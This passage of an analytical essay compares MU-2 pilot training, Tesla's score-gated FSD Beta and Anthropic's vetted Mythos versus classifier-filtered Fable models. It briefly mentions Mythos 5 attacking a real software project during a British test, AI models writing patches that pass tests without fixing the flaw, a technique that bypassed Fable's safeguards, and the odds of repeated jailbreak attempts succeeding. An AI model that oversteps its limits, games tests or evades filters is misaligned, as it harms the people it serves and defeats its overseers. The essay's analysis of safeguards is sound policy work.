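AIN's 2010 article credits the training rule with an "enormous beneficial effect" on Robinson safety and doesn't mention the governor. A fall in total accidents can't show whether the training or the governor was responsible. A breakdown by type of accident might, because the training also covered dangers that a governor can't prevent. For instance, if the pilot pushes the stick forward too sharply, the rotor briefly carries almost no weight, and a wrong correction can make its hub strike the mast. Training probably deserves most of the credit if these accidents fell as much as those from low rotor speed, but the governor probably does if only the low-rotor-speed accidents fell.

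### Why pilots had to comply

The FAA could require training because it already licensed the pilots and registered the aircraft. An instructor had to sign the pilot's logbook after each course, and an inspector could ask to see it. The rule applied to anyone who handled the controls, with narrow exceptions for flights like lessons and maintenance tests. On those flights, a fully trained pilot had to sit at the other controls, and the aircraft could not carry passengers or freight.

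The FAA could also ground the MU-2, and owners knew that people in Congress wanted it to, so they had good reason to support the milder option of mandatory training. In *FAA finalizes safety rules for MU-2B operators*, the AOPA, the main American association of private pilots, was pleased that the agency had favoured training over action against the aircraft itself.

These powers were useful only if the FAA used them. It had had most of them for decades, yet in 2005 it found operators using out-of-date manuals and suspected some of ignoring airworthiness directives. It then did a special round of inspections of the air taxi firms.

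Accident investigation also mattered because the compulsory training contained mistakes. SFAR 108 contained some wrong airspeeds and an instruction to recover from a stall with as little loss of height as possible. By 2012 the FAA was telling pilots of other aircraft to concentrate on lowering the nose, since trying to save height could cause a second stall. Mitsubishi's American company asked for a correction that year, and the NTSB repeated the request in 2014 after investigating a crash at Owasso, Oklahoma. The FAA didn't change the rule until 2016, although it had chosen a special regulation partly because one would be "easy to revise". Because the training was standardized, every pilot learned the faulty stall recovery along with the good procedures for several years.

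### How the MU-2 does on the five tests

The MU-2 also endangered passengers and people on the ground. One of the 35 people killed in the eight years before the rule was on the ground, and most of those killed in Quebec and at Copake were passengers. The case for leaving the hazard in place was therefore weaker than it was for the Camel, where a training crash usually killed only the pupil.

Training removed much of the danger, but pilots had to repeat it every year, and it did little to improve their judgement. Some commenters on the proposed rule pointed out that two recent accidents involved pilots who had flown into severe thunderstorms, and that practising stalls would not have saved them.

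An instructor could step in during a lesson, but most MU-2 pilots then flew without one for the rest of the year, so the rule depended on what they remembered, with some help from the autopilot. Nothing physically stopped an untrained pilot from starting the engines and taking off. Pilots complied mainly because they could lose their licences and insurance and had little to gain by avoiding the course.

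The FAA ordered a fix where the fault lay in a part that owners could afford to change, such as the equipment for flying in ice, and required training for the hazards caused by the wing's design. One commenter asked for the training rule to expire after five years, but the FAA refused. The 2016 version has no expiry date either, so pilots will have to keep taking the course for as long as anyone flies the aircraft.

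## Tesla's driver-assistance beta, rationed by driving score

The FAA made every MU-2 pilot take a course. In 2021, Tesla instead measured how its customers drove and gave a hazardous, unfinished AI driving system first to those with the best scores.

Tesla already sold Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta) extended this to city streets, where the car could also turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights and stop signs. Despite its name, FSD Beta was a Level 2 system, which means the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver stays responsible throughout because the software makes mistakes that it may not detect. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the driver "must constantly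 supervise the feature".

The driver acted like a flight instructor with the software as the pupil, and could override it with the wheel and pedals, much as the instructor in a two-seat Camel could use his own stick. Tesla used driving scores to choose who would supervise the software.

### The Safety Score

Tesla had given earlier versions of the beta to roughly 2,000 people, mostly employees and devoted owners, according to Carscoops. On 25 September 2021 it gave other owners who had bought the Full Self-Driving option a button to request the beta. Owners who pressed it saw a notice, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*, that called this "limited early access". Tesla then scored their driving for at least a week.

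Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* lists the five things Tesla measured: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced disengagements of Autopilot. In a forced disengagement, Autopilot shuts off for the rest of the trip after the driver gets three warnings for inattention.

Tesla combined these into a predicted number of collisions per million miles and converted that into a score from 0 to 100. It has changed the formula several times. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives this conversion for version 2.2, which dates from 2025:

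score = 122.15 − 38.73 × predicted collisions per million miles

A driver with no faults has a predicted rate of 0.572 and scores 100. Each fault multiplies the rate. A forced disengagement multiplies it by 1.32, which lowers that day's score to about 93. A driver loses the same seven points if 1.3 per cent of his braking is hard.

On 11 October 2021 Tesla sent the beta to about 1,000 owners who had averaged a driving score of 100 over more than 100 miles. One of them described it that day in CleanTechnica (2021). According to Electrek, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the company would watch the results for several days before moving on to scores of 99 and below. Fortune (2021) reported that he also told shareholders he was considering a cutoff of 60. By September 2022 a score of 80 was enough. In November 2022 Tesla dropped the requirement and opened the beta to everyone in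 North America who had bought the option.

Tesla's 2025 formula predicts 1.09 collisions per million miles for a driver who scores 80, nearly twice the rate for a driver with a perfect score. So even before Tesla abandoned the threshold, it was admitting drivers who would have been rated much riskier than perfect scorers under its own formula.

### Does a careful driver supervise carefully?

The score mostly measured how people drove without the automation. According to Tesla's *Safety Score Beta*, it excluded driving on Autopilot and the three seconds after Autopilot switched off, which version 2.2 extends to five. If the software made a mistake, the driver's score did not change whether he braked hard in time to avoid a cyclist or noticed too late. Only the forced disengagement measured supervision, and it applied only to drivers who had already received three warnings.

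Driving well manually and supervising the automation are probably related skills. A driver who keeps his distance and brakes early is probably looking well ahead, and he may be less tempted to pick up his phone when the car is steering. But manual driving forces him to pay attention because the car drifts if he looks away, whereas with the automation on he can usually look away without consequence.

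The score was an incomplete measure even of manual driving. InsideEVs described a video by an owner who could speed, ignore red lights and skip his turn signals without losing points. Drivers also knew when Tesla was scoring them, so some probably drove more carefully than usual for a week or two.

The RFC and the FAA both required instructors to have special training or experience. Tesla required good ordinary driving and had customers acknowledge their duty to supervise before they first used the beta.

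Tesla knew each driver's score on entry and how often the car later warned them, so it could have checked whether the score predicted good supervision. It doesn't seem to have published that comparison. Drive Tesla Canada reported in October 2021 that Tesla planned to remove owners from the beta after repeated improper use. That was a better test than the score because it depended on what people did with the system switched on.

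### How drivers supervised Autopilot

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from crashes involving Autopilot, which any buyer could use regardless of driving score. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It examines 446 of them closely, using video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, it relies mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

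In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of those, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Five seconds is usually long enough to avoid a collision. At 70 mph a car covers about 156 metres in that time. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes firmly, at 0.7 g, stops in about 118 metres and so would avoid even a stationary lorry.

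In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The figure for steering was 78 per cent.

These numbers show that when supervision failed, lack of time was often not the reason. They don't give a typical takeover time, because NHTSA reviewed crashes, and drivers who took over successfully didn't crash. They also don't give the share of drivers who supervise badly.

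The cars' own checks did not catch drivers' inattention. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, those vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with further data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention warning before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

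Tesla's system checked for hands on the wheel, but a driver can keep his hands there while thinking about something else. Watching the driver's eyes should work better but also has limits. The NTSB investigated two crashes of Fords with partial automation and found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively counter distraction and disengagement after drivers had looked away from the road.

Taking over from Autopilot could itself go wrong. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas other makers' systems paused their steering and then resumed it. In 55 of the closely studied crashes, the driver seems to have turned off Autopilot's steering without realising it while the cruise control kept running, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds.

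Staying alert was easier for a Camel instructor than it is for a Tesla driver, because lessons were short and the instructor expected the pupil to make mistakes. A Tesla driver may go for weeks without seeing the car make a serious mistake, and is supposed to stay just as alert throughout. Better software makes this harder, because a driver who has to take over every thousand miles instead of every ten gets almost no practice, and the car's mistake may still be fatal.

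### The recall of February 2023

On 25 January 2023, two months after Tesla had opened the beta to all buyers, NHTSA told the company that it had concerns about the software and asked for a recall. It had found the problems in its own tests, according to Michigan Public (2023). Tesla's recall report names four behaviours:

- driving through some junctions on a light that had been yellow for a while
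- not stopping for long enough at some stop signs, particularly when the junction was clear
- responding wrongly to changes in the speed limit
- going straight on from some lanes marked for turning only.

The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, all those that had FSD Beta or were about to get it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars anyway. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, but of no injuries or deaths. Tesla sent out new software over the air, so nobody had to visit a garage.

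The update was needed because choosing good drivers could not fix the car's own behavior. A driver with a perfect score might have braked before the car ran a late yellow light, but the car would still have tried to run it. Tesla said the car could break traffic rules "before some drivers may intervene".

Sopwith's contractors would have needed new drawings and parts to give the Camel a larger tail, whereas Tesla expected to send out its remedy within weeks. But a software fix that is easy to deliver can still be hard to get right. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes a new investigation, opened in October 2025, and some of the complaints were about cars going straight on from turn-only lanes. The software had changed a great deal by then, so this may have been a new fault with the same result.

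### Later investigations

That investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA is asking whether FSD makes some moves so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision".

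In some of the red-light cases, the car stopped properly and then set off again. A car that pulls away at an ordinary 2 metres per second squared is four metres past the line after two seconds. A driver who thought the car was safely waiting has to notice within that time that it has started for no good reason.

NHTSA is also investigating how FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and moved in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect that its cameras' view was poor, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla thought a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The analysis now covers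 about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

Tesla stopped using radar alongside cameras in mid-2021, a few months before it introduced the Safety Score. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". It also said that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the software was impaired or that they needed to step in. If so, even an attentive driver could have failed, because he would have had to judge what the cameras could detect as well as what he could see himself.

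Autopilot had its own recall in December 2023, because its controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. This time Tesla was mainly trying to improve supervision, with better warnings and less confusion about which features were on. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8 per cent of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). After further crashes, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, and it doesn't seem to have published a result.

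Tesla has also been under commercial pressure to ask less of its drivers. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about a feature that seemed to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. She also quoted a public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

In April 2026 NHTSA closed one investigation, into a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, after Tesla updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that none of the incidents involved a major crash. The red-light and poor-visibility investigations do not seem to have led to recalls by early December 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. The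 federal records are redacted, so outsiders cannot easily judge what went wrong.

### Tesla's safety figures

More than a year after the beta's launch in October 2020, Musk said it had not had a single accident. InsideEVs gave much of the credit to testers being extra careful. A clean record over about two million miles would also be weak evidence that the software was safe. Under the 2025 formula, perfect scorers driving manually would have about 1.1 collisions over that distance, and about a one in three chance of having none.

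NHTSA's review later counted 15 crashes involving FSD Beta up to August 2022 and another 60, one of them fatal, in the following year. The number of cars with the beta was also growing quickly, so the increase does not show that the less careful drivers Tesla admitted later had more crashes each.

Tesla also publishes the average number of miles between crashes with its driver assistance on and off. It generally counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Tesla can also miss serious crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

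Comparing Teslas with the system on and off avoids the first problem, but drivers may use the system on different roads. Suppose that cars have one crash per million miles on motorways and three in towns, whether the system is on or off. If 90 per cent of the miles with the system on are on motorways, compared with 40 per cent of the miles with it off, the overall rates are 1.2 and 2.2 crashes per million miles. The system would appear to prevent almost half of crashes, but the whole difference would come from the mix of roads.

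The beta had a similar selection problem. Its early users were unusually careful, so comparing them with average drivers would make the software look safer than it was. Because the rollout was staged, Tesla could have avoided this by comparing drivers just above the score threshold with those just below it, who were nearly as careful but had to wait. The first group of 1,000 was far too small to show a difference in crashes, but later groups might have been large enough. Tesla does not appear to have published such a comparison.

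### What selection achieved

The Safety Score kept the beta to a few thousand cars in October 2021, compared with more than 360,000 by the time of the recall. This exposed fewer people to the software's early faults, and Tesla could have stopped the rollout after each step. The drivers were probably better than average, though nobody outside Tesla can say by how much. Faults such as running late yellow lights and failing to detect glare still had to be fixed, however good the driver was.

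The beta is worse than the Camel or the MU-2 in terms of who gets hurt. CBT News reports that a Tesla using FSD in sun glare struck and killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after a collision in Rimrock, Arizona. In June 2026, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman standing inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). Neither woman had agreed to rely on the supervision that Tesla's customers had agreed to provide.

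Camel pilots became safer with practice, but a driver using Tesla's beta may become less watchful, because each uneventful week gives him more reason to trust the car. Like the Camel instructor, he can take over within a second or two, but only if he is watching the road and has some warning.

Tesla removed the driving-score threshold two months before NHTSA asked for the recall, so the beta reached its largest group of drivers with the four faults still in it. Tesla had set the threshold itself and had customers waiting who had already paid, so it had good reason to lower it. The FAA had no such reason to let MU-2 pilots skip their training.

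## Claude Mythos for vetted users and Claude Fable for everyone else

Tesla lowered its threshold until everyone who had paid could use the same software. Since June 2026, the AI company Anthropic has instead offered one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but it passes many requests about computer security and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos answers more of those requests, and only users Anthropic has approved can use it.

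Tesla wanted to keep out careless drivers, while Anthropic is mainly worried about people who would do harm on purpose.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an outsider break in or crash it, and at writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it as better at both than all but the most skilled humans. One of the flaws it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

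Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could offer such a model widely, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

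Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a public version in less than three months.

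That first release lasted only days. Someone had found a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took the new models out of use. It was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Both models returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

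In October Anthropic replaced its single access list with three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two again share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations working on security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### How one model serves two groups

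Fable's safeguards depend on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. If a classifier detects a forbidden topic, a weaker model that can give an attacker less help answers instead. For most uses of Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over on security topics and Claude Opus 5 on biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or stop a harmless one. Because almost all biology requests are harmless, even an accurate classifier will stop far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and one malicious one.

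These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did have this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Those sessions were unevenly spread across users, because Fable 5 started with almost all biology blocked. A biologist would have triggered the classifiers all day, even though a programmer might never have noticed them.

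In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. If people were asking much the same things as before, most of the requests diverted earlier were acceptable by Anthropic's later standard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defends starting with a blunt classifier on the grounds that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Fable still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not do their work with it.

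Vetting deals with cases that a classifier can't resolve from the wording alone. A web browser's maker and a thief may ask the same question about a flaw in the browser, and the wording may not show which of them is asking. Vetting adds information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, who employs them and what they say the work is for. Anthropic then relaxes the classifiers for that user without changing the model.

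OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and was more open from the start. Individuals could verify their identity and apply, and companies could apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work.

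OpenAI began by checking many people lightly, while Anthropic began by inviting a few organisations. A large programme helps more defenders, including those at small firms and in volunteer projects, but it gives an impostor more chances to get in. Anthropic's October tiers moved it somewhat closer to OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's extra training makes it harder to distinguish a safeguard from a different model, but in both companies' programmes anyone who gains access can still use the dangerous ability.

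### Fable and the two-seat Camel

Fable looks a little like the two-seat Camel, with a classifier in the instructor's role. Before anything goes wrong, the classifier can switch the user to a less dangerous model, as if the instructor could swap the Camel for a gentler Sopwith Pup in mid-air. The underlying model and the aircraft are unchanged, so the danger returns when someone uses the model without the classifier or flies the Camel without the instructor.

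The differences matter more. The two-seater's smaller fuel tank only made room for the second set of controls, whereas Fable's limit itself provides the protection. Two-seat Camels were also rare, while Fable is the version most people use.

A pupil also left the two-seater after a few lessons, but years of harmless Fable use don't qualify someone for Mythos. They have to apply and be eligible. This difference is deliberate, because the classifier is meant to stop some users from learning what they want to know, whereas the instructor was teaching the pupil to fly a Camel.

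### Inexperience and ill intent

More instruction was a sensible response to the Camel's accidents because a pupil mainly endangered himself and wanted to come back alive. But teaching a malicious user of an AI model makes him more dangerous to other people.

For a long time, many people who wanted to do harm lacked the skill to do it. Someone who wanted to spread a disease, for example, usually didn't know how to work in a laboratory. People worry that AI models can supply the missing skill, and researchers have tested this by giving beginners biology tasks with and without AI.

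The results depend heavily on the kind of task. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, according to Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for the model. This tested only whether people could write a plan, which is much easier than carrying one out.

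In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the results. 153 beginners were randomly assigned to work either with AI models or with only the internet on a series of laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group, so the main result was no detectable benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated success rate 1.4 times as high with AI, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

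In a third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked entirely on a computer. They attempted eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners did not know how to get the best answers from them.

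These studies suggest that the AI of 2025 helped beginners a great deal with knowledge and planning, and much less at the laboratory bench. That is somewhat reassuring, but already out of date, because the models in the bench trial were well over a year old when Fable 5.2 appeared. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help, though this is the company's own assessment and not the result of a controlled trial. A new trial with a current model would be far more useful than further argument about the old ones.

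The main concern may be experts rather than beginners. Anthropic's August post discusses at length sophisticated actors, including states with weapons programmes, who know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. They already have laboratory skills and a laboratory, so an AI that is good at planning and troubleshooting might help them more than it helped the novices in the trials.

Access decisions therefore need separate checks for experience and good intent. The RFC could look at a pilot's logbook, and Tesla could look at a driving score. Anthropic can infer from a long career in virology that an applicant is competent, but that is reassuring only if the applicant is also honest. An honest applicant can still be careless, for example by running a powerful agent on a network without monitoring it. Vetting the user also doesn't control the model's own conduct, such as Mythos 5's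 attack on a real software project during a British test.

### What would a fix be?

Better ailerons would have improved the Camel with no downside. The ability to find software flaws is much harder to classify as a defect, because defenders need it for the same reason attackers want it.

Training a model that lacks the ability to hack would probably also make it worse at coding and reasoning, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general skill at both. A steadier Camel would likewise have turned less quickly. Useful and dangerous work overlap in biology, too. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

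Another would be a model that could tell good intentions from bad, but it would have to judge from the conversation, where a competent liar and an honest researcher can type the same words. Better judgement would still be only a safeguard, though a useful one, because it would catch the clumsier liars and spare more honest users.

The most promising kind of fix repairs whatever the AI might attack, rather than changing the AI. Once a software maintainer repairs a flaw and users install the repair, nobody can exploit the flaw. In the Camel comparison, this doesn't count as a fix to the hazardous machine. Its great advantage over a fix to Fable is that it also protects against models Anthropic doesn't control.

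Nobody can patch the human body the way developers patch software. Governments can stockpile vaccines, watch for outbreaks and make dangerous materials harder to buy, but these measures take longer and leave more gaps than a software update. A restriction on hacking ability could in principle end once developers have fixed the most important software, but it is hard to say what would allow a restriction on dangerous biology to end.

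### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The argument for restricting Mythos is therefore largely that it gives defenders a head start on repairs and gives Anthropic time to improve its classifiers before it sells a stronger model to everyone.

In its May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the difficulty now lay in verifying, disclosing and repairing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that "almost none of them has been patched." He also complained that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for too much.

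Repairs were still far behind in November. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, took these figures from it:

| Findings in Anthropic's ledger, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
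| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Fewer than six findings in a thousand were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

That comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed. On that basis, maintainers had repaired about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about.

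KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's arithmetic, also points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the ledger doesn't show the repair. Those repairs may be the most valuable result of Glasswing, but outsiders can't count them. Even for open source, 217 may be too low, because VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and projects usually publish an entry when they have a repair ready.

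Human checking causes much of the delay. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and its staff had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At a thousand a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if Anthropic found no more. The new service offers projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. VulnCheck objects that the service moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received. Anthropic claims that 94 per cent of its findings are genuine. Both figures could be right if the 94 per cent describes findings that people have reviewed, or if curl's maintainers rejected some reports of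 real bugs because they did not consider them security risks.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through each company's programme for approved security users, could repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models had a low rate of complete success. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of all flaws, and neither model was Mythos. But the study helps to explain why an AI that speeds up the search for flaws may speed up their repair much less.

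Anthropic's promises in April had the same imbalance, with up to $100 million of free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Partners could use some of the free access to write fixes, but overworked maintainers also needed more people.

The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were therefore much too short for defenders to finish. Their head start continued after June because Fable's classifiers still limited the public's access to the model's full ability. It lasts as long as those classifiers work and nobody else offers the same ability without them.

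### Leaks, rivals and people turned away

Neither condition is secure. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Restricting access protects a model only if every company that handles the model enforces the restriction. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and had invited about 200 by June, each with employees, contractors and passwords to manage.

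The classifiers can also fail. If a filter stopped a known technique 99 per cent of the time and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that is watching can close the account long before the hundredth. The filter therefore depends on monitoring, which is a good reason for Anthropic to keep records of Fable's use for 30 days by default.

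At the end of April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview on its security tests. Schneier thought that Mythos had never been better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic claimed, because attackers had other models to try. Later scores don't show whether he is right. In Anthropic's own table, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent on one security test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent, but according to a footnote, the companies used different tasks.

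The same table does show how fast the ability spreads within one company. Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests of security and protein design when Anthropic ran it without safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
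| Designing proteins | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

An ability that once justified limiting a model to vetted users soon appears in cheaper models, and the company then has to guard those too. A competitor that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't guard it at all, because users run their own copies. OpenAI's restrictions make Anthropic's more effective, but one capable developer without restrictions would undermine both.

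The restrictions also burden honest people every day. When Fable disappeared in June, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools help defenders and attackers, so taking them away hurts both. Restricting a model hurts defenders more if attackers have alternatives that defenders, who tend to obey rules, won't use. A well-known company can get through vetting easily enough, but a volunteer who maintains an important program alone, or a biologist at a small institute in a country Anthropic knows little about, may find it much harder to prove who they are and what they want.

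Anthropic decides who qualifies, and it chose the first Glasswing partners itself. Most were large American companies, and some, such as Google, compete with it in AI. By contrast, the FAA published its plans for MU-2 training, took comments from owners and had to answer to Congress. Anthropic is a private company that can set its own standards for applicants and change them. It seems to recognize the problem. In April it suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running large security projects of this kind, but six months later it was running the new tiers itself. The government's intervention in June showed that a public authority could overrule Anthropic, though only after the model was released.

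### Amodei's pause

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the public "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and that the pause had delayed some launches.

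The training delay in that article's headline was a separate decision. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The two decisions concern different dangers. Better classifiers stop users from misusing a model, while better alignment changes the model itself and so comes closer to a fix.

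The pause on releases is a stopgap rather than a substitute, because the word "until" gives it a condition for ending and Anthropic is putting people to work on meeting that condition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei had set himself this test in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

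But Anthropic is pausing only until it has a better filter. Once the classifiers are good enough, it will presumably release the next model as it released Fable, with the dangerous abilities intact and a filter in front of them. So the pause is a stopgap, and it leads back to filtering the model instead of fixing it. Amodei seems comfortable with that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

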